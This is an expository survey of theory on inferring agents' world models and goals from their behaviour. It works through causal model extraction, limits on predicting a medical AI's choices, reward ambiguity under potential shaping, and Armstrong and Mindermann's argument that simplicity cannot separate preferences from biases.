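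Practical methods tend to need more than the theorems suggest. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) estimates hidden variables from limited, noisy data, and does so more accurately than the methods it compares against on synthetic and partly synthetic data. However, it assumes that the causal graph and the target of every intervention are already known, that the mixing is linear, and that each hidden variable acts in a direction at right angles to the others. *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a "context module" to an existing generative model and alters parts of the module during training to imitate interventions. It reports that the resulting concepts can be combined to generate new kinds of data, on real and simulated examples.

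An experimenter can often restart a software agent from the same state, change one input and compare the two runs. Such paired data are unrealistic for cells, as Squires and colleagues note, and for most people, because they can't be returned to an earlier state. Even with paired data, an intervention may not be selective, because changing one input can affect several hidden variables.

The theorems also require the mixing function to stay the same across experiments, so a given context must always lead to the same kind of behaviour. Agents that learn can violate this. After a week of false signs, the customer may stop believing them, so the same sign would have a different effect on where she buys her coffee.

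## What does behaviour reveal about the agent's model of the world?

An observer who knows what the customer wants can infer her beliefs from the point at which she changes her choice. Suppose she wants to spend as little time as possible getting coffee. Café A takes her 2 minutes without a queue and 10 with one, Café B always takes 6, and she has to choose before she can see the queue. An experimenter sets up a street market outside Café A and tells her about it. If she still goes there, she must think a queue is less likely than not, even on a market day.

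To find the exact probability, the experimenter announces a lottery. With probability $q$ there will be a market, and otherwise the experimenter will pay people to queue at A. If $p$ is the probability she gives to a queue on a market day, choosing A over B saves her an average of

$$q(4-8p)-4(1-q)$$

minutes. The saving is zero at $q=1/(2(1-p))$. If she goes to B whenever $q$ is below 0.71 and to A whenever it is above, $p$ must be about 0.3. The experimenter then repeats the lottery with an ordinary day in place of the market. If she now switches at 0.56, she gives a queue a probability of only about 0.1 on days without a market, so in her world model markets cause queues.

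### Extracting a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can recover a whole causal model by repeating this procedure. The agent makes a single decision, and the observer knows its utility function (here, the fewer minutes the better) and which variables exist, but not how they affect one another. The observer applies every local intervention, which fixes a variable or changes its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping yes and no. The observer also applies every lottery over these interventions, and the agent always knows which intervention or lottery is in force. If the agent always responds with the best policy, the observer can deduce from its choices the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, directly or indirectly.

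The observer works backwards from the utility. It first uses the switch points to find the probabilities for variables that affect the utility directly, such as the queue, while everything else stays fixed. It can then solve for the variables one step further back, such as the market. The agent's decision is the only response the observer measures, but it is enough to reveal causal links among variables that neither the observer nor the agent can see.

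An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Suppose the customer sometimes makes a choice that loses her up to 0.4 minutes compared with the best one. She might switch anywhere between 0.64 and 0.79, so the observer could conclude only that $p$ is between 0.22 and 0.36. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the extracted probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The observer may miss causal effects weaker than this error. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered the causal structure from the agent's choices.

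The extracted model is accurate only because the agent does well. If the customer were wrong about queues, her switch points would reveal her mistaken probability, but she would also lose time in some of the lotteries. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, uses a thermostat to show how hard it is to achieve low regret. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. To succeed under any wiring, an agent would need to track what each part does.

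Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The theorem has exceptions, but they depend on exact coincidences. For example, if a market made the wait at A less predictable without changing its average, the customer's choice would never change, so the observer could not detect the market's effect on the wait.

A more serious limitation is that the agent must have low regret under interventions on every relevant variable. Its decision must also leave those variables unchanged. For example, the customer's arrival must not lengthen the queue. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this second condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title claims this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.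 The proof also assumes that the observer can query the agent's exact policy as often as they like. Levine lists proving a version for a finite number of observed choices as an open problem.

### Agents that pursue chained goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. Suppose a robot fetches coffee from a machine that jams with probability 0.3 each time the robot presses the button. The robot can always clear the jam and try again. An observer can give the robot any goal and wants to learn the probability of a jam from the robot's actions alone.

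The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then get at most $k$ jams in ten button presses, or turn right and then get more than $k$ jams in ten presses. The robot can't control the jams, so it should choose the likelier outcome, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ jams | Probability of more than $k$ jams | Better first turn |
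|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

As the observer raises $k$, an ideal robot switches from right to left at 3, the median number of jams. The observer divides this by the ten attempts to get an estimate of 0.3. A less capable robot may switch too early or too late. If it achieves every such goal at least half as often as an ideal robot would, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

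More attempts give a more precise estimate. Let $n$ be the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and suppose it achieves every goal of that length with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate $\hat p$ of any transition probability $p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to press the button and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds another, so ten attempts make $n=21$. With $\delta=0.5$, the error is then at most about 0.20. With a thousand attempts, it is at most 0.02. Even if the robot succeeded only a tenth as often as an ideal one, a thousand attempts would limit the error to about 0.05. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ even for agents that usually fail. For nearly ideal agents, it is smaller still, of order $\delta/\sqrt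 n+1/n$.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

An agent that cares only about the next step reveals much less. If the robot had to choose between two buttons for its next cup, its choice would show which it thought more reliable, but the probability of a jam on either button could still be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's policy to narrow down the transition probabilities, even if the agent is ideal. Agents with longer goals can also do well without knowing about rare events. If the machine leaked once in 10,000 presses, a robot that never had to plan more than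 ten presses ahead could safely ignore leaks.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the extracted probabilities was still low, and it fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In this small environment, a low average failure rate was therefore enough to keep the average error low.

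Like the previous theorem, this one recovers the true probabilities because the agent succeeds in the real world. To recover the agent's own model, one can instead assume that its policy is nearly ideal *according to that model*. The same procedure and error bound then apply to the agent's beliefs. A robot that wrongly believed the machine jammed half the time would switch at 5, and the observer would correctly infer that belief.

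An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose jams and queues tend to start in the same minute. To plan for any goal, the robot needs only the probability of each combination of jam and queue in the next minute, given the current state and its action. It doesn't need to know whether jams cause queues or queues cause jams. But if someone replaced the machine with one that never jams, the robot would need to know which causes the other to predict the queues.

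### What the extracted model leaves open

Neither theorem shows how the agent represents its model. A robot could store the right first turn for every goal in an enormous table, or it could simulate the machine and count the jams, and the observer would get the same answers either way. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Levine notes that the earlier theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model at all.

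Both procedures also depend on knowing the goal. If the customer disliked queues so much that standing in one felt like 4 extra minutes, her switch at 0.71 would mean that she thought the probability of a queue on a market day was about 0.07, not 0.3.

### Two models that fit the same record

An observer who can't set up lotteries or assign goals may still want to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer can do this after watching the agent in its original environment. The paper represents the agent's world model as a structural causal model that accounts for its behaviour, without claiming that the agent computes this way. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, where utility ranges from 0 to 1.

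An agent is called grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for what would follow from each decision there. That is, $\hat P_d(v)=P_d(v)$ for every decision $d$, where $\hat P$ is the probability in the agent's model, $P$ is the true probability and $v$ stands for the values of all the variables. This might be reasonable to assume of an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer must also know the results of every decision, so the agent must have tried them all, and an agent with settled habits would not supply such data.

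In the original environment, the observer can predict that a grounded agent will choose whatever works best. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise recoveries. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and on hidden characteristics that divide patients into five equally common kinds. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives two world models the AI could have. Each pair of entries shows whether the patient recovers on treatment 0 and on treatment 1.

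| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Original environment, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share recovering | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

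Both models fit everything the observer could record in the original environment, where the AI prefers treatment 1 under both. If blood pressure is fixed at 1, the AI still prefers treatment 1 under the first model but prefers treatment 0 under the second. The models match for patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose pressure was already 1. They differ for the other 60 per cent, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at a pressure of 1.

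### When the observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between decisions $d$ and $d^*$ as the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$ in the agent's model. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ has a positive gap over it in every model that fits the data. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for this. Let $z$ be the value at which the intervention fixes a variable, and $c$ whatever the agent observes before it decides. In the record for decision $d$, let $f_d$ be the share of cases with both $z$ and $c$, $m_d$ the average utility in those cases, and $u_d$ the share of cases in which the variable had some value other than $z$. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if, for some $d$,

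$$\frac{f_d\,m_d}{f_d+u_d}\;>\;\frac{f_{d^*}\,m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{f_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The left-hand fraction is the worst case for $d$, and the right-hand fraction is the best case for $d^*$. Cases in which the variable already had the value $z$ keep their recorded outcomes. The other cases, which make up the share $u$, could have any outcome after the intervention changes them. The worst case for $d$ assigns them all utility 0, and the best case for $d^*$ assigns them all utility 1. The share $u$ appears in the denominators because any of these cases might also end up in situation $c$.

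The medical AI observes nothing else before deciding, so both denominators equal 1. On treatment 1, the 40 per cent of patients whose pressure was already 1 all recover, so the worst case is a recovery rate of 0.4. On treatment 0, half of those patients recover, so the best case is $0.2+0.6=0.8$. The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, which is the gap in the second model. The gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as $0.2-(0.4+0.6)=-0.8$. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record does contain some information, since without it both bounds would be −1.

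The observer could predict the AI's choice if more patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Suppose a share $s$ of patients did, and they recovered at the same rates as before. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 would be $1.5s-1$, which is positive when $s$ is more than two-thirds. Prediction is easy only near the conditions already observed. In this example, even a large difference in recovery rates isn't enough to predict the choice when most patients have never been in the new condition.

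### Other environments and unspecified changes

Data from more environments can help. Suppose a new ward fixes patients' blood pressure at 1 and puts them all on a low-salt diet, and only 20 per cent of the original patients met both conditions. The observer then has no relevant data on the other 80 per cent. Now suppose the AI is also grounded in a ward where everyone is on the diet and 40 per cent have a blood pressure of 1. With that ward's data, the observer lacks relevant data on only 60 per cent. Bellot and colleagues prove that the best bound combines the most favourable worst case for $d$ and the least favourable best case for $d^*$ from all the available environments, so data from a new environment can tighten the bound but can't loosen it.

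These results require the observer and the AI to know exactly what will change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the lower bound on every preference gap is −1, whatever the record contains. The AI has to make its own assumptions about the details of the change, and the observer can't tell what it will assume.

Partial information about the change makes the bounds less extreme. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40 per cent, but nobody knows why. For patients with a pressure of 1, the lower bounds are −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −1 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. These bounds are not always as tight as possible, so an AI may be more predictable than they imply.

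### Perceived fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether the AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful. By one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the outcome would have been the same had the patient been of a different gender or race, for example. The fairness gap is the expected outcome in that imagined case minus the expected outcome in the actual one, both according to the AI's model.

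Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour cannot narrow this fairness gap to a range smaller than 1. If 60 per cent of patients in one group recover on a certain treatment, the AI may believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of those same patients would have recovered had they belonged to the other group. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero, so an observer can never show that the AI considers its decisions unfair. The range is also too wide to show that the AI considers them nearly fair. Data on the other group don't help, because its members may differ in hidden ways.

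Harm is easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if the patient doesn't recover on it but would have recovered on the default treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, but a grounded AI knows how often each treatment works. If the recovery rate is $r$ on the treatment and $r_0$ on the default, the share of patients that the AI believes the treatment harms is at least $\max\{0,\,r_0-r\}$ and at most $\min\{r_0,\,1-r\}$.

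In the original medical environment, 40 per cent of patients recover on treatment 0 and 60 per cent on treatment 1. If treatment 1 is the default, a grounded AI must therefore believe that giving treatment 0 instead harms between 20 and 60 per cent of patients. The paper prints different limits, which seem to be a slip because they fit the share of patients who would recover on *both* treatments. If every patient would recover on either treatment, the printed lower limit on harm would be 100 per cent, although neither treatment would harm anyone. The slip doesn't affect the general point that behaviour limits what a grounded AI can believe about harm.

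### Imperfect agents and proxy goals

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the bounds for the medical AI, allowing its probability for any event in the original environment to be wrong by up to 0.1. By sampling random models within that margin, they found lower bounds of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for a perfectly grounded AI. Random search can miss the most extreme models, so these bounds are slightly too narrow, and direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than $\lambda$, the lower bound on the preference gap has to exceed $\lambda$ instead of zero.

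Assumptions about causal structure can tighten the bounds. For example, the observer may know that patients' ages account for any association between blood pressure and recovery that isn't caused by blood pressure's effect on recovery. The observer can then learn something about patients who have never had a blood pressure of 1 from the record of others of the same age who have. But this assumption constrains the AI's choices only if the AI also knows about the role of age.

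The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than recovery, such as its own measure of health, which is usually but not always good when a patient recovers. Bellot and colleagues assume that among patients who recover, this measure is good with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The observer sees only the recoveries, not this measure. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the worst case for a treatment is now $\alpha$ times the share of patients who had a pressure of 1 and recovered on that treatment, and the best case for the other treatment is 1.

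With $\alpha=0.9$, the lower bounds are $0.9\times0.4-1=-0.64$ for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and $0.9\times0.2-1=-0.82$ for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Even with $\alpha=1$, the first bound would be $-0.6$ instead of the original $-0.4$, because the AI might also count some patients who don't recover as healthy. With $\alpha=0$, both bounds are $-1$, and data on recoveries would not help the observer predict which treatment the AI will choose.

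## Why can behaviour be predicted without knowing the goal?

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, the observer knew the medical AI's goal but not its beliefs. Suppose instead that the observer and the agent both know exactly how the environment works, and the observer wants to find the agent's goal. Even a complete record of the agent's behaviour won't identify the goal, because different goals can lead to exactly the same policy. The observer can therefore predict the agent's next action as well as anyone could without knowing its goal.

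### One free number per state

Consider a soft-optimal agent, which chooses better actions more often. Let $r(s,a)$ be its reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the agent's policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$$

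The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Economists use the same equations in dynamic discrete choice models.

Now pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose we add a bonus to an agent's reward when it enters a state and subtract the same bonus when it leaves. Along any path, the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for the deduction for leaving the starting state, which the agent can't avoid. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change in 1999 and called it potential shaping.

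To check that it leaves the policy alone, suppose that every $V(s)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$. The new action value is then

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')-\Phi(s')]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so $V(s)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, as supposed. Kang proves that the equations have only one solution, so this must be it. The factor $e^{-\Phi(s)}$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the policy.

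No other change to $r(s,a)$ has this property. The first equation gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and substituting this into the second gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$$

Every choice of $V$ on the right produces a reward that fits the policy, and no other rewards fit it. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) state both parts of this result in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They credit several earlier papers with describing the ambiguity, including *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

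With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy has four probabilities in each state, but they add up to one, so it supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other 10 are left undetermined. They are the values $V(s)$, one for each state, which measure how good the agent considers that state. Behaviour shows how the actions within a state compare, but it doesn't reveal these values because the agent never chooses between states directly, only between actions that lead to them.

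The simplest choice is to set every $V(s)$ to zero, which gives $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. If the customer's choice of café has no later consequences, this reward on an A-day is −0.22 for buying at A and −1.61 for buying at B. It fits her behaviour perfectly but adds no information beyond her habits.

The policy leaves at least ten numbers free. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known and fix the amount of randomness in the agent's choices, because doubling both the rewards and the randomness doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If an observer doesn't know the amount of randomness, there is generally an eleventh free number. If the reward also depends on the state the agent reaches, the total rises from 40 numbers to 400, and the policy still fixes only 30 of them.

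An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards are consistent with its policy. The observer can again choose any value for each state. This fixes the expected reward of the best actions, but every other action can have any expected reward that keeps it worse than the best. A soft-optimal agent reveals more because how often it takes a worse action shows how much worse that action is.

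### Two agents in a corridor

The free numbers start to matter when the environment changes. Suppose an agent begins in a hall with two buttons. "Left" opens a corridor to room L, and "right" opens a corridor to room R. Once in either room, the agent can only leave, which ends the episode.

One agent gets a reward of 2 for leaving from room L. Another gets a reward of 2 for pressing "left" and doesn't care where it ends up. Every episode lasts two steps, so we can ignore discounting. Both agents press "left" with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.88$. Their rewards differ only by potential shaping, with $\Phi=2$ in room L and 0 elsewhere. The shaping adds 2 for pressing "left" and subtracts 2 for leaving from L.

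Now someone swaps the corridors, so that "left" leads to room R, and tells both agents. The agent that wants to leave from room L now presses "right" 88 per cent of the time. The agent that likes pressing "left" keeps pressing it as often as before.

There are many possibilities besides these two. Let $D$ be the reward for leaving from L minus the reward for leaving from R. To match the record, the reward for pressing "left" must exceed the reward for pressing "right" by $2-D$. After the swap, pressing "left" gains that amount but loses $D$, so its total advantage over pressing "right" is $2-2D$.

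| Extra reward for leaving from L | Extra reward for pressing "left" | Probability of "left" before the swap | Probability of "left" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Since $D$ can be any number, the record is compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 after the swap. An observer who used $\log\pi$ as the reward would assume that $D=0$ and confidently predict that the agent will keep pressing "left".

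Before the swap, pressing "left" always led to room L, so an observer could not tell whether the second agent was rewarded for pressing the button or for arriving in the room. If it were rewarded for *arriving* in room L from the hall, it would switch buttons after the swap, because potential shaping that depends on the state actually reached leaves the policy unchanged in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues show how widely the rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ. If the reward may depend on the next state, an observer can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same, and can give impossible outcomes any reward at all. Neither change affects behaviour in the original environment. They also prove that if the environment changes, an observer can pick any expected reward for each action whose outcomes are now different,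 and some reward function will match all of these choices and still fit the original behaviour. Even small changes are enough. A robot trained in a simulator meets slightly different physics in the real world, and if that difference affects the outcomes of every action, the theorem applies to all of them.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Whether the ambiguity is harmful depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues give a test for this. Let $f(r)$ be the data that an agent with reward $r$ would produce, and let $g(r)$ be the quantity the observer wants to calculate. The ambiguity is harmless for calculating $g$ if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. The table applies the test to potential shaping, for rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ inferred from a soft-optimal agent.

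| What the observer wants to know | Is the ambiguity harmless? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will do in the same environment | Yes | The policy is the same |
| The best possible policy for the agent's goal, in the same environment | Yes | All action values in a state shift equally |
| How much better one policy is than another from the same start | Yes | Both totals shift equally |
| What the agent will do if an action is no longer available | Yes | The remaining action values still shift equally |
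| How much better one state is than another | No | The shift differs between states |
| What the agent will do if its actions have different effects | No | The shifts no longer cancel |

So an observer can improve on an agent without knowing its reward exactly. In the original corridor, every reward in the previous table makes pressing "left" every time the best policy, but the agent presses it only 88 per cent of the time. Van der Laan and colleagues use the same fact to compare policies. They substitute $\log\pi$ for the true reward, and the differences between policies are correct even though this reward may be wrong.

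Removing an action is harmless only if the agent is soft-optimal. Suppose a customer buys 80 per cent of her coffees at A, 15 per cent at B and 5 per cent at a third café, C, and her choice has no later consequences. If A closes, she will buy 75 per cent at B and 25 per cent at C, because the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. If she had always gone to her favourite café, she would have bought every coffee at A, and her record would not show whether she prefers B or C.

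Transport planners need forecasts of this kind. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people choose routes and daily activities, that a reward that reproduces drivers' current routes may not give a credible forecast of the effects of a toll or a road closure. Potential shaping would not change the forecast for a single soft-optimal driver, because a closure removes an action and a toll subtracts the same amount from every reward that fits the data. But to forecast the effect of a toll, the planner has to know how much a euro is worth to the driver in units of reward, and nobody can learn that from a record in which prices never varied. The planner also has to allow for other drivers, because traffic from a closed road moves to other roads and slows them down, which changes the effects of the driver's remaining actions.

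### Belief or desire

The customer's purchases would be ambiguous in another way even if each choice had no later consequences. If she is soft-optimal and chooses A with probability 0.8 on A-days and 0.3 on B-days, the value of A minus the value of B must be $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ on A-days and $\ln(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$ on B-days.

One explanation is that her tastes never change but her beliefs do. An open café A is always worth 4.47 to her, a closed one is worth 0, and B is worth 3.08. On A-days she is sure that A is open, so its advantage over B is $4.47-3.08=1.39$. On B-days she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A is open, so its expected value is 2.23 and its advantage over B is $2.23-3.08=-0.85$.

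The other explanation is that her desires change but her beliefs don't. She always knows that A is open, but on B-days she prefers B, perhaps because she is buying for the colleague who likes it. Both explanations give exactly 0.8 and 0.3.

A continuum of explanations involving false beliefs also fits her behaviour. Suppose she believes that A is open on B-days with probability $p$. Her choice on those days depends on $p$ and the value of an open A only through their product, so an observer who assumes a different $p$ can still fit her choices by changing the values. With $p=0.9$, an open A would have to be worth 22.3 and B 20.9. With $p=0$, the values would be 2.23 and 0.85.

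The belief explanation works only if finding A open in the morning doesn't change what she expects at noon. She might think, for example, that the staff close at odd moments. If she did learn from each visit, her choices within a B-day would no longer be independent, and an observer could look for that dependence in the record.

Like the two agents in the corridor, the two customers respond differently to a change. If someone puts up a reliable sign saying that A is open, the customer with the false belief will choose A 80 per cent of the time on B-days, while the customer on an errand will still choose it 30 per cent of the time. They also need different kinds of help. On a B-day, someone could help the first customer by telling her that A is open or bringing her a coffee from there, but the second would rather have a coffee from B.

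The procedures in the previous section for extracting an agent's beliefs avoided this problem by assuming that the goal was known. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids it by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct. If the customer's beliefs on B-days are false, this assumption leads us to infer a preference for B instead.

### Goals or mistakes

So far the agent has chosen sensibly, given its beliefs. But on A-days the customer still buys one coffee in five from B, and Kang's equations are consistent with two explanations. One is that she chooses partly at random. The other, which economists prefer, is that she always makes the best choice, but each café's appeal rises or falls slightly each time for reasons only she can see, such as a friend waiting at B. Kang proves that if these changes follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, both explanations give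 every possible record the same probability. But steering her back to A would help her if her choice was random, and get in her way if she had a private reason for going to B.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well the agent chooses. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer knows the entire policy $\pi$ and the environment, and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

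Without further assumptions, every reward function $R$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$, because a planner could ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$. A customer who buys all her coffee at A may love A, or she may hate it and be very bad at avoiding it.

This ignorance is a problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Regret here is how much less reward the policy is expected to earn than the best policy for that reward function. Suppose a coffee from each café is worth between −1 and 1 to her, so the largest possible regret is 2. If she loves one café and hates the other, a helper who tosses a coin to pick between them has an expected regret of 1. A helper who always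 picks the same café has a regret of 2 if it is the one she hates.

### Does simplicity pick out the right goal?

A planner that ignores its reward seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Their argument has five steps.

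1. Any program that prints a pair $(p,R)$ needs only a short addition to apply $p$ to $R$ and print the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Any program that prints the policy needs only a short addition to print a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs $\pi$. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
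3. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. If $(p,R)$ fits, so does its opposite, an agent whose reward is $-R$ and whose planner treats every reward as if it had the other sign. The two minus signs cancel. The opposite pair is almost exactly as simple, so simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from what she wants least.
5. The reasonable pair, meaning the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs.

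These steps imply that an observer who prefers simple explanations will choose a degenerate pair over the reasonable one. The first four are almost theorems. Their main weakness is that program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring every operation in these steps to have a short program.

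They call the fifth step a conjecture and give three reasons for it. The first is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The reasonable pair would have to explain why this effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second reason is that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so choosing a pair takes information that the policy doesn't contain. The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that derives people's goals from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

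These reasons show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is complex too. Suppose that brains contain something like a set of desires and a planner that acts on them. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might then calculate the desires first and the plans second. Making that program also print the desires and the planner would add very little to its length, so the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

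If the shortest program does not work this way, Armstrong and Mindermann's point about biases is stronger. Their reasonable pair determines both what the person does and how far each action falls short of what she wants. A program that prints only her behaviour can leave out the shortfalls, and if no short calculation recovers them from the behaviour, the pair needs a longer program. So the fifth step depends partly on how brains produce behaviour, which we can't settle by reasoning about programs. Brains may also have no single part that corresponds to a reward. The shortest program might then consist of many interacting parts, and someone would have to decide which of them count as goals.

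A broader objection is that the argument would also rule out finding the laws of physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but degenerate splits are also possible, such as a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists still rely on simplicity to find laws, apparently with success. But they can also set up new initial conditions and test whether a proposed law holds, and a law that only listed past events would make no prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so observing her further can't favour one pair over another.

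Step 4 is harder to avoid, since it applies even if step 5 is wrong. A strict preference for simplicity might still favour a pair over its opposite. In the usual formal version, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the opposite pair's prior would be about a thousand times lower. But this assumes a language in which maximising is shorter to write than minimising. In a language with the reverse bias, the same rule could favour the opposite pair.

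The opposite pair is easy to rule out if we assume that people tend to get more of what they want than of what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to this assumption about what people are like, but they point out that no amount of observing people can supply it. They call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, because people routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

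Soft-optimality is one such assumption. It narrows the possible goals from all reward functions to those that differ by one free number per state. But it can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's errors are systematic, and an observer who assumes random errors will mistake a repeated error for a desire. If the customer walks to B on B-days out of habit and regrets it every time, the observer will conclude that she prefers B.

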